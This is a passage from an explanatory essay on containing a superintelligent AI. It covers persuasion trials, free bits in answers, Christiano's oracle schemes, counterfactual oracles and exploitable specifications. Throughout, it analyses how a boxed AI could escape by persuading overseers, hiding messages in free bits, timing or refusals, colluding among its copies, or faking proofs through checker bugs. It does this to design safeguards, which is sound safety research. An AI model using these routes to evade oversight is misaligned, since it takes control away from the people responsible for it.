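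The rules he wrote after the second game favour the AI in some ways. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, has sole power to release the AI and may not consult friends. A real project could drop all three conditions. The rules favour the gatekeeper in another way, because the AI does not win if the gatekeeper merely accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. Accepting blueprints is the purpose of Dalrymple's plan, so the plan has to rely on the proof and the specification for protection.

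### Trials with real AI systems

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a much larger test. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults took part, and 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. On average, the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

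In the same trial, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect. If that continued over the six or seven orders of magnitude in Dalrymple's critical period, the effect would grow by about 10 or 11 points. The AI would then be very persuasive, but it could not make people believe whatever it wanted. The trend may not hold over such a large range, though, and computing power was not the main influence on persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. An AI could therefore become much more persuasive without becoming much larger.

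Six of the same researchers later worked on *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with experts, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. After the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place, it still led by 4.1 points.

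Its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to about 55 words every minute and a half, like the debaters. Normally it replied almost instantly, with an average of 294 words. Under the limit, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. A project that had to let staff read an AI's messages could likewise keep them short and slow. But a much more capable AI might not need so many words, and the number of facts may not fully explain persuasiveness even now. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that telling a model to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so.

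In the debaters' study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up, typically ten months later. This is reassuring about elections but less so about containment, because an overseer has to let the AI out only once.

People in the same study were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with their sense that their partner had lied (r = 0.05). Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, but an overseer would need to hear the correction before acting.

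### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

None of these trials tested whether a trained person would break a rule. Participants risked nothing by agreeing 16 points more with a policy, whereas an overseer who lets the AI out betrays colleagues and may lose a career. The trials that measured what people did are more relevant, although the actions were still easy.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in total, in which models asked people to sign real petitions. A conversation with a model raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so an AI's effect on opinions is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. The extra signatures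 came mainly from people who already supported the cause. If overseers are similar, the main risk is an overseer who already thinks the AI should have more freedom.

The study closest to an AI requesting access is *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026). In it, 120 online workers each made four decisions with an AI's help, and in two of the four the AI had a hidden goal. In one case, a coding assistant meant to help build a website tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder. Across the four kinds of decision, people chose the option that served the manipulative AI's hidden goal 65.4% of the time, though some might have chosen it anyway. When a weaker model followed the conversation and privately warned the user, the figure fell to 30.4%. But the warnings also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice with an honest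 assistant.

These workers had no security training and no rule against granting access, so a real overseer should be harder to persuade, but the contained AI would be far more capable than the model in this experiment. There is little reason to expect the exact figures to carry over to a control room. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people and found that results differed between countries and between policy, finance and health. An AI's use of manipulative tactics also did not reliably predict its success, so a monitor that looks only for such tactics could miss successful persuasion.

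Experience may help overseers resist persuasion. According to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people complied less over repeated interactions once they discovered the AI was unreliable. That protection would fail against an AI that stayed reliable until it had something to gain by lying.

Requiring several people to agree should help more. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of persuading an overseer in any one conversation. If one overseer can open the box alone, the AI has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent conversations. If it must persuade three overseers on the same occasion, and their decisions are independent, its chance over 300 occasions is only about 0.03%. But the decisions would not be independent if one argument worked on all three, such as a claim that only the AI could solve an emergency. The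 Oxford paper also predicts that a superintelligent AI would play on rivalries and institutional weaknesses, which a committee may have more of than a single person.

### The dispute over a textbook

Some useful answers are long texts, such as the textbook a commenter proposed in the 2010 discussion of Christiano's post. The boxed AI would write it, with exercises, so that people could understand the theory and build a friendly AI themselves. The commenter was partly sarcastic about how hard people are to fool, but did think a textbook was more feasible than an automatic test for friendliness. To weaken any manipulation, each generation of researchers could write a new textbook for the next.

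Christiano was very afraid of giving an AI such a powerful channel. He replied that a book that could take over its reader's mind could also make that reader write an equally destructive book for the next generation.

A sceptic answered that no AI, however intelligent, could write a "mind-destroying grimoire", because text and diagrams read slowly on a printed page could not quickly and reliably take control of just anyone. Volunteers could read the book first, and if it harmed them, others could detect and isolate them because they would still have only ordinary human intelligence. An opponent replied that humans had already written such books and called them bibles, then asked whether the sceptic would notice a gap in the theory if a superintelligence had covered it with the best hand-waving ever written. The sceptic was "not confident at all" of noticing, and would not have trusted such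 a textbook even from well-meaning human experts, because the hard part was choosing the axioms.

The two sides still disagreed about whether a book can control its readers, but agreed that it can mislead them. The trials give the sceptic some support on control. In the 2025 trial, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model, presumably because a text cannot answer objections, though a textbook by a superintelligence would be a very different test. The evidence supports the opponent on misleading readers, since ordinary people already fail to notice false claims by today's models. Misleading readers is enough to make the textbook unsafe, because they could remain sane and still build the wrong AI.

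Dalrymple avoids the problem by never asking for a textbook. The weaker AI systems that help people write the specification would also explain each part of it in something like a blog post. People would check the explanations and the specification before the contained AI was given the task, so it could not influence them. This is a strong reply for the battery, but a weaker one if engineers later ask a chatbot to explain a strange design, because the contained AI could have arranged the design to mislead the chatbot. Wachowiak and colleagues' result suggests that a weaker model can still protect people from a stronger one, but their two models were only a generation apart.

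### Opening the box without being persuaded

Overseers might also release the AI because they want the work it can do. Christiano himself wrote in the 2010 comments that if a boxed AI did productive work for society, it would almost certainly get out "without ever saying anything at all". The Oxford paper describes a related danger, that an AI becomes so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off.

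Some commenters thought the AI could put moral pressure on its overseers just by existing. It might create humanlike minds inside the box, which would die if the operators switched it off and which it could torture until the operators released it. An overseer who believed this might waver before receiving any message. Christiano replied that such a danger would exist even without a box.

Money is a more ordinary reason. On the podcast, Dalrymple said that the biggest cost of his plan to an AI company would probably be the change to its business model. Instead of serving one product on the web, it would have to build new tools, institutions and several layers of verification. He argued that this was still better than stopping, which is mostly what companies had promised to do if their models became too dangerous. That comparison works only while companies expect to keep the promise. If a rival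 releases a similar model as a chatbot, the company will compare containment with the rival's profits instead of with stopping.

Fear of rivals could also lead governments and armed forces to want an unrestricted AI. Dalrymple explained that even a leader who understands the danger may race ahead if unsure that the other side understands it too. A general who expects an enemy to use an unrestricted AI has a reason to demand one, even if the AI has never argued for its own release.

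This objection applies even if the AI is bad at persuasion, because its usefulness alone gives people a reason to relax its limits. The pressure to do so will probably grow with the same abilities that make the AI worth containing. Keeping the AI silent would not help. The decision to relax the limits would have to belong to people who gain nothing from it.

Dalrymple planned to guard against commercial pressure in ARIA's £18 million competition, but it was cancelled before the safeguard could be tested. Applicants would have had to describe their legal structure and bylaws, and explain why the people making safety decisions would give full weight to harm to the rest of society. He didn't expect any existing organisation to meet that standard, so the winner would probably have been a new one.

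## How much an answer can carry: communication limits

A contained AI that nobody talks to can still influence people if it can choose which answer to give. The length of an answer is a poor guide to this influence. If a question has only one correct answer, the AI has no choice, even when that answer is a huge file. It can have many options for even a short file if almost any file would pass the check.

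### Free bits

If the checker would accept any of K answers, the AI can choose among them and so controls log₂ K bits, which are the answer's free bits. Two acceptable answers give the AI one free bit, four give it two, and each further doubling adds one. If only one answer is acceptable, the AI has no free bits.

The number of bits the AI controls in the battery example depends on how engineers put the question. They might ask for any safe controller in a 10-megabyte file, which contains 80 million bits. In Dalrymple's design, the gatekeeper keeps the battery safe whatever the large network proposes, so a check for safety alone could accept every possible file. The AI would then control all 80 million bits, enough to hold more than a dozen novels or a large computer program. Even a stricter check that rejected all but one file in a million would remove only about 20 bits, because log₂ of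 a million is about 20.

They could instead ask for three settings of a simple controller, each a whole number from 0 to 99, which gives a million possible combinations. If the checker accepts any combination whose expected cost is within 1% of the lowest possible, and 1,000 combinations qualify, the AI has about 10 free bits. If the checker accepts only the combination with the lowest expected cost, and breaks ties by taking the first in numerical order, the AI has none. People still learn which of the million combinations is best, but the AI has no influence over what they learn.

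Free bits add up over many answers. If the AI chooses settings for 1,000 batteries, with 10 free bits in each, it has 10,000 bits, enough for a message of about 1,250 characters.

The question and the checker determine how many answers are acceptable, so a more capable AI could make better use of 10 free bits but could not get more of them.

### A checker that reports one bit

A box can be useful even if it releases only one bit. Engineers might ask whether some controller of a given form meets the battery's specification at a cost below £1 million a year. The AI would give the checker a design and a proof, which would both stay inside the box, and the checker would report only whether the proof passed.

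Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the sequel to his post on encrypted boxes, presents this design as a story about a hostile genie in a bottle. A filter examines whatever the genie submits within ten minutes and always reports at the ten-minute mark, so the genie cannot signal by answering early. The report can take only two values, and people can work out in advance what they would do after each.

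A "yes" is more trustworthy than a "no". The AI cannot fake a "yes", which requires a valid proof, but it can cause a "no" by withholding a proof it has found. To discourage this, Christiano proposed that the operators press a reward button after a "yes" or a punishment button after a "no", and then destroy the AI. An AI that cared above all about which button they pressed first would submit a proof whenever it could find one. He thought such an AI would be much easier to build than one that shares human values.

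The Oxford paper *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers slightly wider channels. If the AI can answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries up to 1.6 bits. Asking for a probability to three figures raises this to about 10 bits, though people may then need fewer follow-up questions. The paper also warns that, even through a narrow channel, an AI could use the content of its answers to push human development in a direction it chooses.

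### Recovering a whole answer

Engineers who get a "yes" learn that a good controller exists, but they still don't have its design. In Christiano's method, they recover the design by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, each to a fresh copy of the AI. They first look for the shortest length at which a copy can find an acceptable design, then determine the design one bit at a time.

In a tiny example, the checker would accept three designs, 0110, 0111 and 1100. The operators don't know this, but honest copies lead them to the first one in eight questions:

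| Can you find an acceptable design… | Report |
|---|---|
| of 1 bit? Of 2? Of 3? (three questions) | No each time |
| of 4 bits? | Yes |
| of 4 bits, beginning with 0? | Yes |
| beginning with 00? | No, so it begins with 01 |
| beginning with 010? | No, so it begins with 011 |
| that is exactly 0110? | Yes |

The rule selects the shortest design the copies can find. If several designs are equally short, it selects the first in numerical order. If every copy submits a design whenever it can, no copy influences which design is selected. The checker examines at most one proof per question.

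But the method is slow. The controller in the 10-megabyte file would require at least 80 million questions, which would take about 1,500 years at ten minutes each.

### The faster version with random constraints

Christiano also outlined a version that needs far fewer questions. The operators add random conditions until only one acceptable design is left, then let the AI submit that design in full.

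A suitable condition might be that the bits in positions 2, 3 and 7 add up to an even number. The operators toss coins to decide which positions to include and whether the total must be even or odd. Any particular design then has a 50% chance of meeting the condition, and a chance of 1/2ᵏ of meeting k such conditions. If N designs are acceptable at the start, an average of N/2ᵏ remain after k conditions. Of 1,000 near-optimal settings, about 31 would remain after five conditions and about one after ten.

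The operators don't know N, so they have to find the right k. They draw up a long list of conditions and look for the largest k at which a copy can still find an acceptable design that meets the first k. This k will be close to log₂ N, and usually only one or two designs will be left. To check whether there is only one, they ask a copy to produce two different designs that meet all k conditions. If it can, they start again with new conditions. Otherwise, a final copy submits the full design, and the AI again has no choice about what the design contains.

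Binary search keeps the number of questions small, because each answer halves the range of possibilities. For an answer of up to a trillion bits, about 40 questions can find the length, since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. The right k cannot be much larger than the number of bits in the answer, so finding it takes about 40 more. Christiano's total is therefore about 80 questions, which would take a little over 13 hours. The 10-megabyte controller would need about 55 questions.

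The output is roughly a random choice from the acceptable designs. Christiano acknowledged that this protects people only if typical acceptable answers are harmless, and gave the example of a world in which almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity. Engineers would also need typical acceptable answers to be good, because a random file that passes a check for safety alone would be noise, and its trades would be worthless.

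### Why Christiano abandoned the method

The method assumes that each copy submits a design whenever it can, so a single false refusal can defeat it. In the tiny example, suppose that 1100 contains a hidden message that would help an AI escape. The copy that the operators ask for a design beginning with 0 could submit nothing, even if it could produce one. The operators would conclude that the design begins with 1, and honest answers from the remaining copies would lead them to 1100.

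The faster version is even easier to abuse. If the copies falsely refuse throughout the search for k, the operators will conclude that only one design was acceptable from the start. The final copy can then submit any acceptable design. For the 10-megabyte controller, fewer than 30 false refusals would give the AI back all 80 million free bits.

Christiano argued that a copy that refused falsely would suffer the punishment it most wanted to avoid, and that the other copies could not repay it. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the copies might coordinate without contact, because each could predict what others in the same situation would do. Another commenter suggested that they might gain an escaped AI that served a compromise between all their goals. Christiano replied that the right goals would prevent this. For example, an AI that wanted only to produce its first paperclip as soon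 as possible would have no use for ruling the world later.

Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, had a subtler objection, which draws on a puzzle from his post *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). One AI wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. If the millionth digit of pi is odd, the paperclip AI controls a universe that could produce 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit is even, the staple AI is in control, and the numbers are reversed. Before either AI knows the digit, both would gain from agreeing that whichever one ends up in control gives control to the other, because each would exchange a half chance of 10¹⁰ for a half chance of 10²⁰. The puzzle is whether the paperclip AI should keep to that deal after calculating the digit and finding that it is in control.

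The copies in Christiano's scheme are in a similar position. In the tiny example, the honest answer to five of the eight questions is "no", so five copies face punishment even if all eight cooperate with the operators. A copy that has read its question but not yet looked for a design doesn't know whether it will be one of the five. At that point, every copy might favour a deal in which some of them falsely answer "no" so that an AI escapes and rewards them all. If the AI keeps to deals it would have made before it knew the facts, a copy that then finds a design will withhold it, even though submitting it would have earned a reward.

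The contributor cousin_it raised a related worry, that an AI with a broad enough idea of what might exist outside its box could conspire with AIs it has never encountered. Christiano eventually added a note to the post saying "This scheme doesn't work at all" and referred readers to the two contributors' comments. He had already conceded that nobody knew how to prove a theorem of the form "a rational agent will do X". For example, an AI might leave its reward button alone because it suspected it was in a simulation and that the real reward depended on not pressing the button.

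These objections show that nobody can rule out a trained AI coordinating in this way, not that one would. That is still a problem, because the scheme was supposed to be safe with an AI whose goals are hostile. Better theory would help only partly, because knowing what an ideal agent should do doesn't establish what a particular AI will do. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* reports some theoretical progress: its author and Christiano later worked out a seemingly workable approach to a variant of Dai's puzzle.

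### Proving a "no"

Another way to repair the method is to make the AI prove its refusals. This is harder than proving a "yes", which takes only one acceptable design. A "no" means that no possible design is acceptable, and a written proof of that might have to go through them all.

An interactive proof can avoid this. The AI acts as a prover and answers questions from a small program called the verifier, which uses random numbers to detect false claims. The whole exchange can take place inside the box, so only the verdict leaves.

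Here is how it works for designs of just two bits, x and y, when the only acceptable design is 11. The product xy equals 1 for that design and 0 for the other three, so adding up xy over all four designs counts the acceptable ones. The true count is 1, but the AI claims that it is 0. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101, a prime number.)

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y, written as a formula in x. The true formula is x·0 + x·1, or simply x. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie, so the AI has to send a false formula. It sends the constant 0.
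2. The verifier picks a random x between 0 and 100, say 37. The true formula gives 37, and the AI's gives 0. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so at most one of the 101 possible picks would have hidden the difference.
3. The AI now has to defend the claim that 37y, added up over y = 0 and y = 1, comes to 0. It needs another false formula, this time in y.
4. The verifier picks a random y, calculates 37y for itself and compares the result with the AI's formula. Again, at most one pick in 101 would hide the lie.

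The AI's false "no" therefore goes undetected at most about 2% of the time. A larger prime makes this chance negligible. The number of rounds grows only in proportion to the number of bits, although the number of possible designs doubles with each bit.

Around 1990, computer scientists proved that the same idea works for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes (a result written as IP = PSPACE). This includes every question in Christiano's method, because a computer could try the possible designs one at a time, reusing the same memory. An interactive verifier would almost always reject a false "no". The AI could still decline to take part, but the operators would know they had no answer and could stop instead of drawing a false conclusion.

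The theorem limits the verifier's work and the prover's memory, but it doesn't make the prover's work feasible. In the basic version, an honest AI has to add up a term for every possible design. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible 300-bit designs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Problems with a helpful structure allow shortcuts, and *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (2023) looks for efficient protocols for one family of algorithms. For a neural network of any useful size, though, there is no reason to expect that even a superintelligence could finish the calculation.

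### The unique-answer rule

Dalrymple would fix this by requiring the AI to give the whole answer at once, with a proof that it is the only correct one. The proof stays inside the box because it too would have free bits. A proof with 1,000 places where the AI could write two steps in either order could carry a 1,000-bit message.

This rule doesn't depend on how copies of the AI treat one another. In Christiano's method, the operators conclude from a series of refusals that no other design is left, whereas Dalrymple's checker has a proof that none is left.

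Such a proof is easy for some questions. Suppose the battery has to deliver 20 MWh over two hours, a in the first and b in the second, and wear is the only cost. If wear grows with the square of the energy delivered in each hour, the task is to make a² + b² as small as possible. Because a + b = 20, a² + b² equals 200 + (a − b)²/2. This is smallest only when a and b are equal, so 10 MWh in each hour is the only correct answer.

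But if wear depends only on the total energy delivered, every split causes the same wear. If the controller can set the energy in steps of 0.1 MWh, there are 201 equally good splits, and the AI has 7.7 free bits. The engineers can remove them with a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the most even split.

Neural networks have many more ties. The neurons in a layer can change places without affecting what the network does, as long as their connections move with them. In a layer of 100 neurons, the choice of order gives the AI about 525 free bits. Requiring a standard order removes these bits. The proof must also show that no other network is as good as the one submitted, which is much harder because a neural controller's cost function usually has many low points scattered among an enormous number of possible networks.

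Claiming that an answer is unique amounts to a "no" answer, since it means that no other answer passes. Christiano made this point in 2010 about the Riemann hypothesis. He thought there was probably no reasonably short proof that a given proof of it was the shortest, however intelligent the AI. A commenter pointed out that a computer could check this by trying every shorter string, but conceded that this is hopeless for more than about 2⁷⁰ strings. A program could try all million combinations of the simple controller's three settings in a reasonable time, but then the AI would be unnecessary. The rule is most useful between these extremes, for problems whose structure allows a short proof of uniqueness that people would struggle to find.

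On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Dalrymple allowed for something "close to uniqueness", with a limit on how much information the AI can transfer. For example, the AI might prove that each of the controller's three settings must lie in a particular range of ten consecutive numbers. At most 1,000 combinations would then be acceptable, which leaves the AI about 10 free bits. The operators could reduce this further by rounding each setting down to a multiple of ten. Ten consecutive numbers round down to at most two different values, so at most eight combinations could leave the box, and the AI would have three free bits. Rounding would make the controller slightly worse, and the checker would have to confirm that the rounded settings were still safe.

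The rule raises both ends of the safe range. The dangerous capability is higher because an AI that wants to send messages has almost no way to send them. But the required capability is also higher, because the AI has to prove that its design is the only correct one as well as that it is safe. This extra work is slight for a small problem with a convenient structure, but it may be impossible for a large neural network.

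### Refusals and timing

Even when a question has a unique answer, the AI can decide whether to submit it. Each question therefore has two possible outcomes, an answer or nothing, and m questions can produce 2ᵐ different patterns of answers and refusals. An AI that can solve all of them controls up to m bits.

Ending the session at the first refusal lowers this limit. The AI can then refuse at any one of the m questions or not at all, which gives m + 1 possible outcomes, or log₂(m + 1) bits. For 1,000 questions, the limit falls from 1,000 bits to about 10.

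A real project might not want to be so strict, because even an honest AI will fail to answer some questions. If the project stopped at the third refusal instead, there would be about 167 million possible patterns of refusals over 1,000 questions, and the AI would control about 27 bits. Christiano's original method cannot use this precaution, because it relies on the AI answering "no" many times. The method could use it if the AI had to prove every "no", because then only a missing proof would count as a refusal.

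The fixed reporting time that Christiano proposed prevents the AI from signalling through timing. Here are the totals for 1,000 questions about batteries:

| What the AI can choose | Free bits without precautions | Precaution | Free bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 near-optimal settings to submit | About 10,000 | Require proof of a unique answer | 0 |
| Which second to answer in, within ten minutes | About 9,200 | Release every answer at a fixed time | 0 |
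| Whether to answer | 1,000 | End the session at the first refusal | About 10 |

(The table leaves out leaks through the hardware, which depend on the box.)

A few refusals could still do harm if people change their plans because of them. For example, engineers might ask for ways to divide a national grid into regions that can run independently. If the AI refuses every such question but readily designs a single central controller, they may conclude that only central control is feasible. The AI would then have influenced a major decision without submitting any false statements. Engineers could prevent this by deciding in advance what to ask and what to do after each possible result, but then they couldn't follow up on anything they learned. They could also give the refused questions to a different AI, although Yudkowsky's objection about coordination applies here too.

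### Messages from separate runs

Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, examines an extreme case proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which the AI can only answer yes-or-no questions and the operators reset it after each answer. He concludes that the AI might in principle be able to smuggle out a dangerous message, even though each reset removes the memory it would seem to need to build up a long one. Whether it could do so in practice is unclear, and depends on how well it can hide that some of its answers are dishonest.

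Runs could spread a message across many answers without memory, because they all start with the same program. Each could work out the message that all the others would choose, then use clues in its question to estimate its place in the sequence. If question 57 mentions the results of the first 56, the run answering it can send the 57th bit. Operators can make this harder by leaving earlier results out of their questions and asking the questions in random order, but a long engineering project can hardly avoid building on its own results.

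To send a message through yes-or-no answers, the AI also has to lie. About half of the bits in a message will match the true answers by chance, so a 100-bit message takes about 50 lies. The Oxford paper recommends giving the AI questions that people could eventually solve themselves, and checking a random selection of its answers after it has given them. If the testers check one answer in ten, the chance that they miss all 50 lies is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The selection has to be made afterwards, because an AI that could predict it would answer those questions honestly.

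This works less well for the problems people most want a contained AI to solve, since they may have no other way to find the answer. With a proof checker, the AI can lie only by refusing to answer, and to expose a false refusal someone has to find the proof it withheld. The Oxford paper suggests putting the same question to several different AIs that cannot communicate. A lie would succeed only if they all told the same one, which is less likely if they have different goals and don't know one another's. But refusing is an obvious lie that they might all choose without communicating.

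### Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about an AI that only answers questions: it is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. The paper proposes two ways to get useful work from such an AI.

A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose its answer from a short list that people approved in advance. Engineers could write 32 battery controllers themselves and ask the AI which will cost least next month. The AI's answer would carry five bits, but the AI could not add anything to the controllers. Its reward might depend on how its choice ranked, from 1 for the cheapest down to 0 for the most expensive. When there is no obvious way to judge an answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest comparing it with a random choice from the same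 list. If the AI recommends a research project, for example, a funder could support that project and a random one, then reward the AI based on the difference in results.

Answers that are safe individually may be unsafe in combination. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, people believe that any message of up to five bits is harmless, but they need a ten-bit answer to choose among 1,024 possibilities. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If nobody can judge the first half until the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can split into parts and check one at a time. They also insist that each oracle should optimize only for the reward for its current answer, since an oracle with longer-term goals could spread a message over many answers.

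A counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length because it relies on removing the AI's reason to manipulate anyone. Most of the time, the operators shut the AI down without a reward before they read its answer. Occasionally, at random, there is an "erasure", in which nobody reads the answer and an automatic system scores it and gives the reward. Since the AI can earn a reward only when nobody will read its answer, it gains nothing by writing a message to a person, and it does best by answering every question as if nobody would read the answer.

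For forecasts, the score could be minus the square of the error. If demand on the grid is equally likely to be 20 or 40 gigawatts, a forecast of 30 scores −100 whichever happens. A forecast of 40 scores 0 half the time and −400 the other half, averaging −200. Honestly reporting the average demand therefore gives the highest expected score.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what would happen when nobody saw its answer, but it remained wrong about what would happen when people did. A counterfactual oracle is therefore better suited to questions whose answers don't change when people hear them, such as battery design, where publishing a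 controller doesn't affect whether its proof is valid. The proof checker could also score an erased answer immediately, whereas a forecast can't be scored until the events it predicts have happened or failed to happen.

The counterfactual design depends on assumptions about the AI's goals, which is its main weakness for a plan that trusts the AI with nothing. An AI that cared about other AIs' rewards, or about the world after its own shutdown, would still have a reason to put a message in an answer that people read. Even an AI that cared only about its own reward might cooperate with other oracles. It could use its message to persuade people to build something that rewards every oracle, in the hope that another oracle's message would do the same for it during an erasure. Because the design doesn't limit the answer's length, the message could use every free bit in the answer.

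### Is there a safe number of bits?

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. But a message's danger depends on what its readers can do with it. Thirty-three bits are enough to single out any person on Earth. A single bit could cause a catastrophe if people had agreed to switch on a lethal machine after a "yes". The reader could also be an AI outside the box, which could notice a pattern in the settings of a thousand batteries that no engineer would look for.

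A small number of free bits lets people consider every possible outcome in advance, which was Christiano's reason for starting with one. Ten bits allow 1,024 outcomes, which a team reviewing ten a day would get through in about 15 weeks. Twenty bits allow about a million, which would take the same team 287 years. By this standard, the limit depends on how fast people can review outcomes and how well they can recognise a dangerous one.

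Probability gives another way to set a limit. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable answer is dangerous. With n free bits there are 2ⁿ acceptable answers, so the expected number of dangerous ones is 2ⁿp, and the chance that at least one exists is no higher than that. The worst a hostile AI can do is submit a dangerous answer if one exists, so the risk is at most 2ⁿp, and each extra free bit doubles this limit. If p is one in a billion, ten free bits raise the limit to about one in a million. With 30 free bits the limit passes 100%, so it gives no assurance.

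It is hard to know p. If engineers tested 3,000 randomly chosen acceptable controllers and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that p was below about 0.1%. Three free bits would then allow a risk of up to 0.8%, and ten would allow a risk of up to 100%. Testing alone therefore justifies only a few free bits, and only for dangers that the tests can detect. Tests of how a controller runs a battery, for example, would not detect that it served as a signal to another AI.

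No number of bits above zero is safe for every question. At zero bits the AI has no choice to misuse, but a real box cannot quite reach zero as long as the AI can refuse to answer. If a superintelligence were asked a thousand questions with provably unique answers, with the answers released at fixed times and the session ending at the first refusal, it could still send about 10 bits in total, because it could choose when to stop.

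## Exploiting the specification

An AI with no free bits cannot choose its answer, but if the specification is badly written, the only answer that satisfies it can still do harm. The checker cannot confirm that people wrote the right specification, or that the real battery behaves like the model.

### How a certified battery can do harm

Kang and Kim (2026) argue in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that a safety proof moves risk rather than removing it. The risk moves to the proof checker, the mathematical theory behind the proof, the definitions in the specification, and the fit between the model and the deployed system. The battery can go wrong in all four places.

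The specification may omit a harm. Suppose it keeps the charge between 10 and 90 MWh and requires the battery to answer every emergency call, but doesn't limit how fast the power may change. A certified controller can then switch between charging and discharging at 40 MW every quarter of an hour, a swing of 80 MW. The grid can probably absorb that from one battery. But if fifty sites install the same controller and it reacts to the same prices, they all switch together, and the swing is 4,000 MW, about the output of four large nuclear reactors. All fifty proofs are still valid, because each covers only one battery.

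A mistake can also leave a rule in a specification with no effect. Suppose an engineer wants to exempt a nearly empty battery from emergency calls by applying the rule only when the battery holds at least 30 MWh, but types 300 instead. The battery can hold at most 100 MWh, so the rule never applies, and a controller that ignores every call satisfies it. Moon and Varshney's test for empty specifications would miss this mistake, because the specification's limits on the charge still require a real proof.

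The world model may be wrong because its equation, s′ = s + u/4, leaves out losses. If the battery loses 5% of the energy it discharges, it uses about 21 MWh to deliver 20. The gatekeeper treats a charge of 30 MWh as recoverable because the model predicts that a full call will leave exactly 10. The call actually leaves about 9 MWh, which is below the floor. The gatekeeper cannot catch the error because its own calculations use the same model.

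A bug in the checker can be worse than any of these, because anyone who can prove one contradiction can prove any statement. Suppose an AI finds a way to make the checker accept 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by 45 gives 0 = 45, and adding 5 gives 5 = 50. The AI can now prove that a battery with 5 MWh left has 50 MWh, well within its limits, and it can certify any controller.

The underlying theory could also contain a contradiction, but this is the least pressing worry. Kang and Kim explain that a consistent theory cannot prove a false claim that something never happens. If the charge could fall below 10 MWh in the model, some sequence of steps would take it there, and the theory could prove this by working through them. If it also proved that the charge never falls that low, it would contradict itself. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency,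 but mathematicians have relied on the standard theories for about a century without finding a contradiction.

### Why a strong optimiser makes small gaps matter

The missing 5% matters only when the charge is between 30 and about 31 MWh, which is less than 2% of the range that the gatekeeper allows. A controller that spent equal time at every charge level in that range would fail fewer than one call in fifty. A good controller sells as much energy as it is allowed to while the price is high, so it could spend much of the evening peak at exactly 30 MWh. The operator is also likely to call during the peak, when power is scarce, and a full call at 30 MWh would fail every time. The controller doesn't have to be hostile to cause these failures, because the most profitable behaviour keeps the charge right at the limit, where the model's error matters.

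Searching through more designs makes this worse, because a larger search is likely to include designs with larger overestimates. Suppose the world model's estimates of each design's yearly profit have random errors with a standard deviation of £10,000. If ten designs are equally good, the one that looks best will seem about £15,000 better than it is. With a million equally good designs, the overestimate grows to about £49,000.

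The unique-answer rule stops a hostile AI from picking a design because it does harm, but it doesn't close the gaps. It may make them more important, because the AI has to submit the design that scores best in the model, and that design is especially likely to benefit from the model's mistakes. Christiano's method of adding random conditions would select a more typical design, which would probably earn less but would be less likely to sit at exactly 30 MWh in the evenings.

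### Imprecise probability

The exact probabilities in a world model will almost always be slightly wrong, and a contained AI could exploit the errors. Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute that assuming a single probability distribution would compromise most of his plan's safety benefits, though he thought the rest of the plan would still improve on current practice.

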